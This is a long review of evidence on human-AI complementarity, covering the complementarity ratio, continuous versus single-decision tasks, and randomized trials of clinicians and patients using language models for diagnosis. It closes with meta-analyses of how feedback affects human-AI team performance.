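# Human-AI complementarity in continuous, real-time tasks and in single decisions: what the evidence shows

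## What complementarity means and how a continuous task differs from a single decision

Human-AI complementarity occurs when a person and an AI system together do a task better than either does alone. Researchers in medicine, management and human-computer interaction look for it because many people now work alongside AI systems that could do part or all of the job unaided, which raises the question of what the pairing adds. Most of their experiments use single decisions, such as a doctor reading one scan or a paid online worker judging whether one hotel review is fake. The case doesn't change while the person weighs the AI's advice. But a lot of work is continuous, and the situation changes while the person is acting, as when an endoscopist steers a camera through a colon, a pilot flies through weather, or a tutor answers a waiting student. Judging whether results from single decisions carry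 over to continuous tasks requires a strict definition of "better" and a clear account of how the two kinds of task differ.

### Complementarity, augmentation and the ratio

The literature has several names for the same standard, which a human-AI team meets only if it outscores whichever of its two members does better alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) call it human-AI synergy in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*; Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2024) call it complementary team performance in *Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration*; and Heydari (2026) calls it strong complementarity in *Adaptive Complementarity in Human–AI Systems*.

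Augmentation is a weaker standard than complementarity because the team only has to outscore the person alone, whether or not it outscores the AI. Augmentation still matters where law, ethics or safety rule out full automation, as Vaccaro and colleagues point out. Elsewhere, adding a person to an AI that scores better alone adds expense and lowers performance. Distinguishing augmentation from complementarity requires an AI-alone baseline, which is the AI's score on the same task with no human involved.

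A single number makes the comparison easy to read. *A Test for Evaluating Performance in Human-Computer Systems* (2022) proposed dividing one mean score by another, which for complementarity gives:

complementarity ratio = team score / max(human score, AI score)

Where higher scores are better, a ratio above 1 means complementarity. In an invented example, the human scores 70, the AI 80 and the team 76, so the ratio is 76/80, or 0.95. This is augmentation, because the team did better than the human alone, but not complementarity, because it did worse than the AI alone.

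It helps to see where the four lost points went. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, sort every case by whether the human's own judgment, the AI's output and the final decision are each right or wrong. Suppose the scores above count correct answers in 100 cases, and the cases fall out like this:

| Who is right when working alone | Cases | Team gets right |
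|---|---|---|
| Both | 58 | 58 |
| Only the human | 12 | 8 |
| Only the AI | 22 | 10 |
| Neither | 8 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 76 |

Compared with the AI alone, the team gains 8 cases in which the person kept a right answer despite wrong advice and loses 12 in which the person overrode right advice, for a score of 80 + 8 − 12 = 76. Compared with the human alone, it gains 10 cases in which the person took good advice and loses 4 to over-reliance, which means following the AI when it is wrong and one's own judgment was right, for a score of 70 + 10 − 4 = 76. Complementarity requires a net gain in both comparisons. Someone who always knew whom to believe would score 92, so a better team was possible.

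That room comes from two places, according to Hemmer and colleagues. Human and AI may have different information, as when a radiologist can talk to the patient and the AI sees only the pixels, or they may process the same information differently. Neither helps unless somebody can tell, case by case, which of the two to trust. Vaccaro and colleagues discuss a pair of real results that show how much this varies even within one experimental design, with the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI of the same accuracy. On fake hotel reviews people alone got 55%, the AI 73% and the team 69%, a ratio of 0.95. On photographs of birds people got 81%, the AI 73% and the team 90%, a ratio of 1.11. (Pooled over many experiments, teams beat humans alone but fall short of the better member.)

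The ratio requires a scale with a real zero, and scores where lower is better have to be inverted first. The supplement to *A Test for Evaluating Performance in Human-AI Systems*, a version of the same work, gives an example from a kitchen game scored by the number of steps to finish. The human took 37.82 steps, the computer 34 and the team 38.37. The raw scores give a ratio of 1.01, which looks like a small success, but the inverted scores give 0.89. The choice of scale also affects the size of the ratio, though not which side of 1 it falls on. In the bird task, the ratio of 1.11 looks modest, yet errors fell from 19% to 10%, and the ratio is about 2.1 when computed on odds instead of percentages.

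Averages can also mislead, because a team mean can exceed both baselines even when many individuals would have done better by leaving the task to the AI. For this reason, *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reported the share of participants who beat both their own unaided accuracy and the AI's, alongside the average gain. Complementarity is also purely relative. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, observe that an unskilled person and a bad AI can be complementary just by being less bad together. They add that one can compute complementarity only afterwards, once the right answers are known, and that the usual definition leaves out the time and effort the gain required. Leaving these out matters a good deal when the task has to be done in limited time.

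### Single decisions, sequential tasks and real-time tasks

A single decision is one judgment on a fixed case. *What is an intelligent system?* (2020) calls such actions episodic and gives the example of an access system that recognizes a face and opens a door. What the system did for the last visitor does not affect what it does for the next. By contrast, when a robot crosses a room, each movement determines where the next one starts.

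Psychologists have long studied the second kind of decision chain under the name dynamic decision making. *Thought Bubbles* (2023), a paper on how game players form mental models, describes these as tasks in which later actions depend on earlier ones and the environment changes either by itself or because of what the person did. Separating these two sources of change is useful for studying human-AI teams. In a sequential task, each decision changes the situation for the next, but the situation may stay the same until the person acts, whereas in a real-time task it changes whether or not the person acts. The subway operators in *Computational Modeling of Human Adaptation in Urban Infrastructure Management under Extreme Conditions* (2026) face a real-time task, the harder kind, because they must decide when to suspend trains during a flood while the water keeps rising.

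| Task | Does an action change the next situation? | Does the situation move on if the person does nothing? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single decision | No | No | Reading one X-ray |
| Sequential task | Yes | Not necessarily | Ordering stock, turn by turn |
| Live conversation | Yes | Partly: the other person waits, but not for long | Tutoring a student |
| Real-time task | Usually | Yes | Flying an aircraft |

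Live conversation falls between the sequential and the real-time task. Each remark changes what can be said next, and taking turns gives each speaker some time to think, but if a silence goes on too long, a student may lose track or a customer may hang up. In *Designing for Continuous Interaction with Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Wintersberger, Van Berkel and colleagues class conversational agents as interaction in discrete steps. This fits a person typing to a chatbot that will wait indefinitely, but it fits less well when a human tutor reads an AI's suggestions while a child waits for a reply.

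Van Berkel, Skov and Kjeldskov (2021) distinguish intermittent, continuous and proactive interaction with AI in *Human-AI Interaction*. In intermittent interaction, the user makes a request and the system responds, which ends the exchange, as when someone asks a phone for the weather. In continuous interaction, the system takes in an unbroken stream of input and gives feedback when it has any, while the user carries on and may ignore it. Their example is an image-recognition system that marks possible polyps on the video during a colonoscopy. In proactive interaction, the system acts on its own when sensors detect some condition, as when lights come on at dusk, and the user may not notice.

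These categories overlap with the task types but are not the same. Van Berkel and colleagues also give a word processor's spelling checker as an example of continuous interaction, but a letter does not change while its writer is away. Conversely, a pilot who asks an AI one question in mid-flight gets intermittent help in a real-time task. A study with "continuous interaction" in its title can therefore involve none of the time pressure that makes flying hard. *Addressing the Synergy Gap* (2026) treats the timing of communication as a design choice because some settings call for a constant flow of information and others for an occasional intervention.

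### What changes when the task does not stop

In a continuous task, each action changes the next situation, which makes it harder to measure how well the AI performs alone. For X-rays, researchers can get this baseline quickly by giving the AI the same images that the doctors saw. They can't do the same with a recording of a flight, because an AI at the controls would soon have been somewhere else, facing situations the human pilot never met. The AI has to fly the whole route itself. Where that would be dangerous, researchers must build a simulator or do without the baseline. They can still hold external conditions fixed. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), customer demand and the arrival of deliveries were identical for every way of making the decisions, although stock levels then diverged with each order.

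Thinking also takes time, and *Optimal models of decision-making in dynamic environments* (2018) notes that in a changing environment the best choice can change before a person has formed a judgment. D'Ambrosio (2013), in *Some Experiments with Real-time Decision Algorithms*, made the same point in terms of utility. The value of an action depends on when it happens, and therefore on how long the agent took to choose it, so a fast approximate method may beat a slower "optimal" one. The best algorithms in D'Ambrosio's experiments traded time smoothly against quality and did better with deeper computation when time allowed. The same should hold for advice. A correct recommendation that takes four seconds to read can lower the score of a team that had only three seconds. This partly answers Ferrario and colleagues' complaint about hidden costs, since the score in a real-time task reflects some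 of the time spent consulting the AI.

When time is short, checking advice is the first thing people drop. A radiologist who doubts the AI can look again, but someone landing a plane can in practice only follow the advice on trust or ignore it, relying on their existing sense of how reliable the AI is. More explanation may not solve this, because users in continuous interaction are busy with the task and, as van Berkel and colleagues warn, an explanation may distract them from it.

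In a continuous task, partners have to match each other's timing. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, borrow a scale of interdependence from research on human teams. At one point on the scale, one member must finish before the other can begin. Further along, two members go back and forth, and at the far end everyone works as a unit. The closer a team is to that end, the less a good move is worth if it comes at the wrong moment, and acting faster is not automatically better. Researchers have tested this with an AI partner in a cooperative cooking game.

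Real-time tasks do not always give rapid feedback. A person steering a cursor sees at once that it has drifted, but an endoscopist who misses a polyp may learn of it years later or never. Feedback seems to matter, since a re-analysis in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) found relatively higher synergy in studies that told people how their decisions had turned out. If feedback caused that difference, a continuous task with instant feedback could suit human-AI teams better than a single decision with none, even though it leaves less time to think.

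### Compounding and recovery

An error rate that is acceptable for separate decisions can be too high for a chain of actions. If an AI has a 1% chance of error at each step, independently of the other steps, it will get an average of 99 out of 100 separate diagnoses right. But in a chain of 100 steps where any error ruins the whole, its chance of success is only about 37% (0.99^100). To raise that chance to 90%, the error rate per step would have to fall to roughly one in a thousand.

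But most real tasks leave room to correct errors. A cursor that wobbles can still reach its target, and a tutor who explains something badly can try again. Suppose that a person watching the AI catches nine in ten of its errors before they do harm. The harmful error rate falls from 1% to 0.1% per step, and the chance of a run without a harmful error rises from 37% to about 90%. If the person catches only half the errors, the chance is about 61%. On these numbers, a human who is no better than the AI at choosing actions could still help a great deal just by noticing and correcting errors.

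Human intervention can also cause errors. If the same vigilant person sometimes intervenes when nothing is wrong and ruins one step in 200, the chance of a clean run drops back to about 55%. The calculation also assumes that errors are independent, which is optimistic. One mistake can push a system into an unfamiliar state where the next is more likely, and early recovery is then worth more than the calculation implies. How far errors compound and how often people can undo them vary by task, so the 37% figure illustrates the risk in long chains of steps but does not predict the success rate of any real task.

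### The comparisons a study needs

Testing for complementarity requires scoring the human alone, the AI alone and the two together on the same task, with the same measure and under comparable conditions. In a continuous task, the starting state and the time allowed must also be comparable.

Experiments often leave out the AI-alone score. In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a self-updating meta-analysis of experiments with generative AI, only 171 of 1,955 measured effects, or about 9%, came with one. Without that score, a gain in accuracy can be misread. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) reviewed earlier reports that an AI's explanations improved its human partner's accuracy, and found that those gains had appeared only where the AI alone was more accurate than both the human and the team. The explanations may have persuaded people to defer to the more accurate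 AI.

"Human alone" can also be ambiguous. In the inventory experiment, the team scored 0.5338 and the better benchmark scored 0.4842, a ratio of 1.10, but the "human-only" participants already had recommendations from a conventional ordering algorithm. This is a fair test of what a language model adds to an existing setup, but it doesn't show how people perform without any machine help. For some tasks, one of the baselines is close to zero. In *A Test for Evaluating Performance in Human-Computer Systems*, for example, non-programmers used the language model GPT-3 to write software that neither they nor the model could have written alone.

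In practice, a hospital may only want to know whether a new workflow is better than the current one. Heydari cites a Swedish mammography trial in which AI-supported screening cut radiologists' reading workload by 44.3% with a similar rate of cancer detection. This result is useful for comparing workflows, but it doesn't establish complementarity, which would require comparable scores for the AI and the radiologists each working alone.

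Baselines can also change over time. In Heydari's numerical illustration, a team's score falls from 90 to 85 while the human's unaided score falls from 80 to 70, perhaps from lack of practice. The team's lead over the human grows from 10 points to 15, although both scores have fallen. The AI alone stays at 75, so the team's lead over its better member remains 10 points, and the complementarity ratio rises slightly, from 1.125 to 1.133. Over any long period, one should therefore look at the raw scores as well as the ratio.

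None of this isolates the effect of a task being continuous, because the studies of continuous tasks differ from those of single decisions in nearly everything else, including how good the AI is, how skilled the people are and what the screen looks like. Hughes and Habli sorted 53 papers on "human-AI teams" into five distinct types. The teams ranged from a person and a face-recognition system admitting staff to a building to two people and an AI photographing targets from the air. In the much larger *AutoAnalysis* collection, people, tasks and ways of working overlap so heavily from study to study that Vaccaro and colleagues say their analysis cannot separate the effects of each. If a flight simulator yields a ratio of 1.1 and a diagnostic test 0.9, the continuous task may be the reason, or the pilots may have been better trained, or the diagnostic AI may have been so strong that people had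 little to add. Separating these explanations would take an experiment with the same players, the same AI partner and the same game, in which only half of the players can pause the game.

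## Medical diagnosis: trials of clinicians and patients working with AI

Medical diagnosis suits tests of complementarity because researchers can give the same written case to a doctor, an AI, and a doctor with access to the AI. Since 2024, several randomized trials have done this with large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The AI usually raised doctors' scores, but doctors with access to it did not outscore the AI alone in any of these trials.

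### What access to a chatbot changed

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 American doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases. All could use their normal resources, such as Google and the medical reference site UpToDate, and a randomly chosen half could also use OpenAI's GPT-4. The cases came from real patients and had never been published, so they could not have been in GPT-4's training data. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −4 to 8 percentage points, which is consistent with a modest benefit but not a large one. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%, about 16 points above the doctors who worked without it, after statistical adjustment.

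These percentages are not the share of patients diagnosed correctly. The graders, who did not know whose answers they were reading, gave up to 19 points per case:

| What the doctor wrote | Maximum points |
|---|---|
| Three plausible diagnoses | 3 |
| Findings for and against each of them | 12 |
| The most likely diagnosis | 2 |
| Next steps, such as further tests | 2 |
| Total | 19 |

Nearly two-thirds of the points were for evidence. A doctor who recognized the disease but wrote little about why would have scored badly, whereas a language model gives its reasons at length when asked. Some of GPT-4's lead may therefore reflect fuller answers. On the final diagnosis alone, the doctors with GPT-4 had 1.4 times the odds of doing better, but the interval (0.7 to 2.8) was too wide to show whether GPT-4 helped.

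The model scored 92% alone but added little to the doctors' 74%. Goh and colleagues point to how people used it as a possible explanation. For the AI-alone test, a researcher entered each complete case with instructions that the team had refined by trial and error. The doctors had no training in writing such instructions and could use the chatbot as they liked, and 14 of the 50 had used a language model at most once. They may also have held on to their first impressions. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) points out that the trial tested none of these explanations.

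Access alone did help in a companion trial on a different kind of question. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, asked 92 doctors what to do next for a patient, a question that often has no single right answer. One case involved a lung nodule found by accident, where the best plan depends partly on whether the patient is likely to return for follow-up. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 43.0% and those without it scored 35.7%. GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%, so the complementarity ratio was 0.98, with a wide margin of error.

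The scores look low because the marking scheme listed every answer that an expert panel thought reasonable, and nobody would give them all. Wrong answers lost no points, so longer answers could have scored higher just because they were longer, as the researchers acknowledge. Doctors with GPT-4 also spent about two minutes more on each case, which the researchers suggest may have given them time to consider the patient's circumstances. Either longer answers or the extra time could account for some of the gain.

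### A workflow designed for two opinions

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, addressed the prompting problem by replacing the ordinary chatbot with a customized GPT-4. They reused the 2024 vignettes and marking scheme. The model produced its own assessment of the case, listed where this agreed and disagreed with the clinician's, and critiqued both. Seventy clinicians took part. One group saw the AI's opinion before giving their own, and the other answered first and then revised their answers after seeing it.

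Clinicians averaged 85% when the AI went first and 82% when it went second, compared with 75% with usual resources. The AI alone scored 90% (87% in the paper's results section, which is still the highest of the four scores). The AI augmented the clinicians, but the trial didn't demonstrate complementarity, because the assisted clinicians' scores were only 0.94 and 0.91 times the AI's 90%. The AI-alone score rests on only 30 responses, and its lead over the assisted clinicians was not statistically significant, so the trial also doesn't establish that the clinicians made the AI's answers worse.

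The improvement over the 2024 result is encouraging, but it is unclear how much of it the workflow caused, because no group in the new trial used an ordinary chatbot. The new trial also had fewer first-time users of generative AI (8% of participants, compared with about 32% in the earlier trial). The 75% baseline came from the initial answers of the group that later revised them, so a second look at the case could have improved that group's answers even without AI.

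When clinicians revised their answers after consulting the AI, their score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. Consulting the AI first helped most on this part of the score, where the AI-first group beat the AI-second group by about 9 points. Everett and colleagues suspect that clinicians are more easily persuaded by an opinion before they have formed their own. That is useful when the AI is the better diagnostician, but it would be dangerous if the AI were worse.

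### Good advice ignored and bad advice followed

A more recent trial measured how much good AI advice goes unused. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026), 97 participants, most of them kidney specialists, diagnosed difficult kidney cases. Those in the AI group answered, saw a fixed suggestion from GPT-5, and could then change their answer. Their top three diagnoses included the right one in 57.5% of responses, compared with 37.2% in the group without AI. GPT-5 alone reached 77.1%, so the AI group's accuracy was 0.75 times that of GPT-5.

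In 178 responses, the participant was wrong at first and GPT-5 was right. The participant switched to the right answer in 85 of them but not in the other 93. Only 1 of 69 initially correct answers became wrong after a bad suggestion. These specialists missed far more correct answers by trusting the AI too little than by trusting it too much.

Before seeing any suggestion, the AI group scored only 25.4%, while the control group scored 37.2%. People may put less effort into a first answer when they know that help is coming, or the gap may be due to chance. Either way, the 20-point difference between the groups is a safer estimate of the benefit than the 32-point rise within the AI group.

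In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described by Sánchez, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The suggestions were wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use, so the experiment shows that wrong advice can mislead radiologists but not how often it does so in practice.

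Training in AI literacy may help doctors use good AI advice without protecting them from bad advice. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a trial by Qazi and colleagues in which doctors who had taken a course in AI literacy scored 71.4% with a language model and 42.6% without one. Sánchez describes another trial in which 44 doctors with 20 hours of such training reasoned less accurately when researchers planted serious errors in the AI's suggestions for three of six cases. Because all 44 had been trained, the trial can't show whether untrained doctors would have fared worse.

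### An agent that cites its evidence

If doctors cannot tell good advice from bad, showing them the evidence might help. *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2026) describes PULSE, a system built for this purpose. PULSE proposes diagnoses in eight separate rounds and merges them into ten candidates. It then searches PubMed, a database of medical research, for articles on each candidate and reconsiders the case using a summary of what it found.

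PULSE was tested on 82 difficult cases of hormonal disease, many of them very rare. Its first choice was right in 57% of them. Unaided junior specialists were right in 35%, doctors in training in 23%, and the one senior specialist in 66%. Five junior specialists then revised their diagnoses after reading PULSE's output. They corrected between 35% and 47% of their initial errors, and their final scores were 48% to 56%, all below PULSE's 57%.

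Six other doctors, three junior specialists and three in training, had PULSE's output from the start. They agreed with it less often than the five who revised, and their scores varied more, from 45% to 62%. One doctor in training got 51 of the 82 cases right and one specialist got 49, compared with PULSE's 47. These two doctor-AI pairs were nominally complementary, but they were the best of eleven, and a lead of two or four cases could easily be luck. No assisted doctor beat PULSE at including the right diagnosis in a list of four.

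The doctors and PULSE failed in different ways, so their combined result could have been better. Doctors in training tended to miss rare diseases altogether. PULSE sometimes chose a rarer or more elaborate disease than the evidence supported, for example by upgrading an inherited form of high cholesterol to its more severe variant. An experienced doctor might catch such a mistake, but the collaboration tests included only junior specialists and doctors in training. They therefore don't show how the senior specialist, whose unaided 66% was the best first-choice score of all, would have done with PULSE.

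The table lists the scores. Each study used its own cases and marking scheme, so the ratios are safer to compare than the raw percentages, though the ratios also depend on how hard the cases were.

| Study | Clinicians without the AI | AI alone | Clinicians with the AI | Complementarity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, diagnosis | 74% | 92% | 76% | 0.83 |
| Goh and colleagues, management | 35.7% | 43.7% | 43.0% | 0.98 |
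| Everett and colleagues, AI first | 75% | 90% | 85% | 0.94 |
| Everett and colleagues, AI second | 75% | 90% | 82% | 0.91 |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | 37.2% | 77.1% | 57.5% | 0.75 |
| Huang and colleagues, junior specialists revising | 35% | 57% | 48–56% | 0.83–0.98 |

### Pooling diagnoses made independently

In all of these studies, a doctor made the final decision. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, removed that step and got a different result. They took 2,133 cases from an online platform where doctors practice diagnosis, along with 40,762 lists of possible diagnoses that doctors had already submitted. They gave the same cases to five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Neither the doctors nor the models saw the other group's answers.

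A formula combined the lists by giving each diagnosis one point for a first place, half a point for a second, a third of a point for a third, and so on. It weighted the points from each list by how accurate the list's source had been on other cases, and ranked the diagnosis with the most points first.

Pooling works when the members make different mistakes but share the right answer, as an invented example with equal weights shows. Suppose the patient has disease B. One doctor lists A then B, another lists C then B, and a model lists D then B. A first place earns 1 point and a second place earns half a point, so A, C and D get 1 point each and B wins with 1.5, although nobody put it first. If all three had listed A then B, A would have won by 3 points to 1.5, and the pool would have made the same mistake as its members.

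Four of the five models beat the average doctor, but adding one doctor's list of diagnoses improved every model. One doctor plus one model also did better than either alone, which meets the strict standard for complementarity. The best model left the right diagnosis off its list in 34% of cases, and a single doctor listed it in about 30% of those, or roughly one case in ten overall. When a doctor and a model were both wrong, they seldom chose the same wrong disease. Two models did so more often, so a second model could not fully replace what a doctor added.

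The AI has much less of this independence in trials where it assists doctors. Everett and colleagues saw this in their own system. They had told the AI to analyze each case before considering the clinician's answers, but those answers were already in the text it received. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the clinician had gone first, compared with 3% when the AI had gone first. A clinician has little reason to reconsider a mistaken diagnosis when the AI repeats it.

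It is too early to conclude that hospitals should combine doctors' diagnoses with those of AI models. The models date from about 2024, and the best of them gained least from a doctor's help. A stronger model leaves fewer errors for a doctor to catch, though doctors could still help if they catch the ones that remain. The platform's editors may also have favored instructive cases over routine ones, and Zöller and colleagues regard the measured gains as an upper bound on those in practice. They have not yet tested whether doctors would follow the pooled list, and the kidney trial suggests that many would not.

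### When the patient talks to the chatbot

*Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial, led from the University of Oxford, of 1,298 members of the British public, who, unlike doctors, may not know which symptoms matter. Each participant acted out one of ten medical scenarios. They had to name conditions that could explain the symptoms and decide what to do, from treating themselves at home to calling an ambulance. Some were given a chatbot running GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they normally would, often a search engine.

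When given the written scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group on either measure, so the result does not qualify as augmentation. For naming conditions, the ratio of their success rate to that of the models alone is below 0.37.

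The transcripts show two reasons why participants missed the diagnosis. They often left out details that the model needed. In a hypothetical case, someone with a sudden, violent headache and a stiff neck might type only that they have had a bad headache since last night. That description fits a migraine and gives no sign of a possible emergency. But the models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds of the conversations, about twice as often as participants gave one in their final answers. Often, the model listed the right condition among several others and the participant did not choose it.

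A model can therefore score 95% on a written case and still not help its user. The benefit also depends on how well someone describes the patient's experience and whether someone recognizes the right answer when it appears. In the vignette trials, experts had already written the descriptions. The participants in the Oxford trial were healthy people acting from a script, and real patients may describe their own pain better, or worse if they are frightened.

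One remedy is for the chatbot to lead the conversation and ask for the missing details. Google tested such a system on 98 real patients of a Boston clinic, who talked to it up to five days before seeing their doctor. According to Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs*, the chatbot's suggestions matched the eventual diagnosis in more than half of cases. Doctors watched every conversation live. According to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), they never had to stop one for safety reasons, but they corrected or added to as many as six. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the patients or their doctors did better than they would have without the chatbot.

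### AI advice in working clinics

Researchers have tested language models with thousands of real patients in Kenya, where clinical officers with a three-year diploma provide much of the primary care. A chain of clinics around Nairobi built a language model into its record system to check each officer's notes and raise a red alert when something looked wrong or harmful. An early study of the tool, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), covered 39,849 visits and found that clinicians who had it made fewer errors in diagnosis and treatment. During the study, the share of their visits that began with a red alert fell from 45% to 35%, apparently because they learned to avoid the mistakes that triggered the alerts.

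*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomized trial in 16 of the clinics, with 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and between clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI, but the confidence interval included the possibility of no effect. Expert reviewers rated the AI group's diagnoses and treatment plans as better. Because treatment rarely failed, a much larger trial might be needed to detect any effect of better decisions on patients' health. The researchers mention simulations suggesting that it would take more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in rare events such as hospitalization and death.

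Clinicians again often did not fully follow the AI's advice. Reviewers examined 1,000 of the red alerts and judged 92% of the advice to be safe and appropriate, or mostly so. The clinical officers followed it fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The reviewers thought the officer's choice to follow the advice or not was justified in only 28% of cases.

In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, doctors reviewed 1,469 records from Kenyan clinics that used such a system in 2024. They found actively harmful advice in 115 encounters, and in 67 of these it reached the final notes. The system also helped clinicians remove a risk from their original notes in 118 encounters. The benefits outnumber the harms, but these counts don't reflect how serious each one was.

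Specialists may be better at catching such errors. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* describes a randomized trial in which general cardiologists assessed difficult cases with or without AMIE, a medical model from Google. The cardiologists reported clinically significant fabrications in 6.5% of AMIE's responses. They caught most of these fabrications, and their assessments contained fewer errors overall with AMIE than without it.

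None of these clinic trials let the AI treat patients alone, so they can show augmentation but not complementarity. The same is true of the Swedish mammography trial that Heydari cites. Its full results, which Sánchez summarizes, are stronger than the early ones. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading by two radiologists.

Simulation can provide the missing baseline for a task closer to a whole consultation. *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (International Business Times UK, 2026) covers a study in which Microsoft's system chose which tests to order as well as naming the disease. The system was more accurate than generalist physicians, and its tests had a lower estimated cost. Ordering tests makes diagnosis a sequential task, because each result determines what to ask next.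 A physician who joined partway through would work from the tests the system had already chosen.

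## What experiments on single decisions add up to, and why

The diagnostic trials cover one profession and a handful of AI models, while the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues covers a much wider range of tasks, from spotting fake hotel reviews to classifying photographs. Starting from 5,126 papers, they kept the 74 that reported scores for the human alone, the AI alone and the two together. These papers appeared between January 2020 and June 2023 and reported 106 experiments with 370 measured effects. On average, the teams did better than the humans alone but worse than whichever of the human or the AI did better alone, so the typical result was augmentation without complementarity.

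### What the average hides

To pool such different tasks, Vaccaro and colleagues used Hedges' g, which divides the gap between two average scores by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. The pooled effect was −0.23 when teams were compared with their better member (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07) and 0.64 when they were compared with the human alone (0.53 to 0.74). On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, the average team would score about 2 points below its better member and 6 points above the human.

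The 0.64 may be somewhat too high. Statistical checks suggested that studies in which the team beat the human were more likely to reach publication, but found no such bias in the comparison with the better member. Results also varied enormously. By Vaccaro and colleagues' estimate, about 98% of the variation in the comparison with the better member reflected real differences between experiments and not chance. Two of those differences stand out:

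| Experiments | Effects | Team against better member (g) | Team against human alone (g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 370 | −0.23 | 0.64 |
| AI better than human | 249 | −0.54 | 0.74 |
| Human better than AI | 121 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Deciding between options or giving a number | 336 | −0.27 | 0.65 |
| Creating open-ended content | 34 | 0.19 | 0.52 |

Teams were complementary on average when the human was the stronger member. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. That may be so, but part of the pattern exists because the human made the final decision in more than 95% of these systems. A person who ignored the AI would perform as well as they would alone, so a team with a stronger AI would fall short of its better member by the full difference in performance. The pattern could therefore arise even if people who were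 better than the AI and people who were worse judged its advice equally well.

The advantage of creative tasks is less certain because its confidence interval, −0.09 to 0.48, includes zero, although the difference from decision tasks is unlikely to be due to chance. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that creative tasks do better because, in writing a text or making an image, the person can supply the idea and the AI can do the routine filling-in. The collection has only 34 effects from creative tasks, all published before mid-2023, so it contains little about the language models that people now write with.

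It contains even less about real-time tasks. The coding scheme didn't record whether the situation changed while the participant was thinking, so we can't tell from it how many tasks were real-time. Only 8 of the 370 effects involved video, and even those tasks were not real-time if participants could pause the clip. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) recoded the same studies in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* and found that every effect came from a laboratory or online setting in which participants had one task at a time. The AI decided when to offer advice in only four of the effects. The average of −0.23 is therefore weak evidence about how well a pilot or a surgeon would work with AI.

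### Feedback and the limits of a reanalysis

Berger, Burton and colleagues suspected that the experiments had given people little chance to learn when to trust the AI. The typical study was one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on which answers had been right. Only 10 of the 74 studies, which contributed 98 of the 370 effects, gave participants this feedback.

Studies with feedback had an estimated g of 0.12 against the better member of the human-AI pair, and studies without it had −0.17. The estimated difference was 0.34, with a 95% interval from −0.01 to 0.69. The difference was larger where the AI also explained its answers, with g at 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without. Where the AI gave no explanation, feedback made no detectable difference. Berger, Burton and colleagues infer that explanations help mainly when people can check them against results. This is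 plausible because a fluent explanation can persuade people whether or not the answer is right.

In an October 2026 press release, *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams*, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development called the earlier verdict overly pessimistic. But the reanalysis can't establish that feedback caused the better results. None of the studies randomly assigned which participants got feedback, and the studies that offered it may have differed from the others in other ways. For example, researchers can give immediate feedback only when they know the answer, and they may prefer to give it on tasks that people can learn.

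Berger, Burton and colleagues tried to rule out such explanations by adding other study characteristics to the analysis one at a time, and the result kept the same direction in all 12 models. A single recorded characteristic is therefore less likely to explain the pattern, but several together might, or something that nobody recorded. The 98 effects are also weaker evidence than 98 independent effects would be, because effects from the same study share a task, an AI and often participants. Only four of the ten feedback studies included explanations, so the most striking contrast depends on those four.

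In the three studies with usable records of each successive case, participants came to side with the better-performing AI over time only when they had informative signals to go on. This comes closer to showing that people learned. But people who learn to side with a more accurate AI can only approach its score, and to exceed it they have to learn when the AI is wrong.

### How many errors the human must catch

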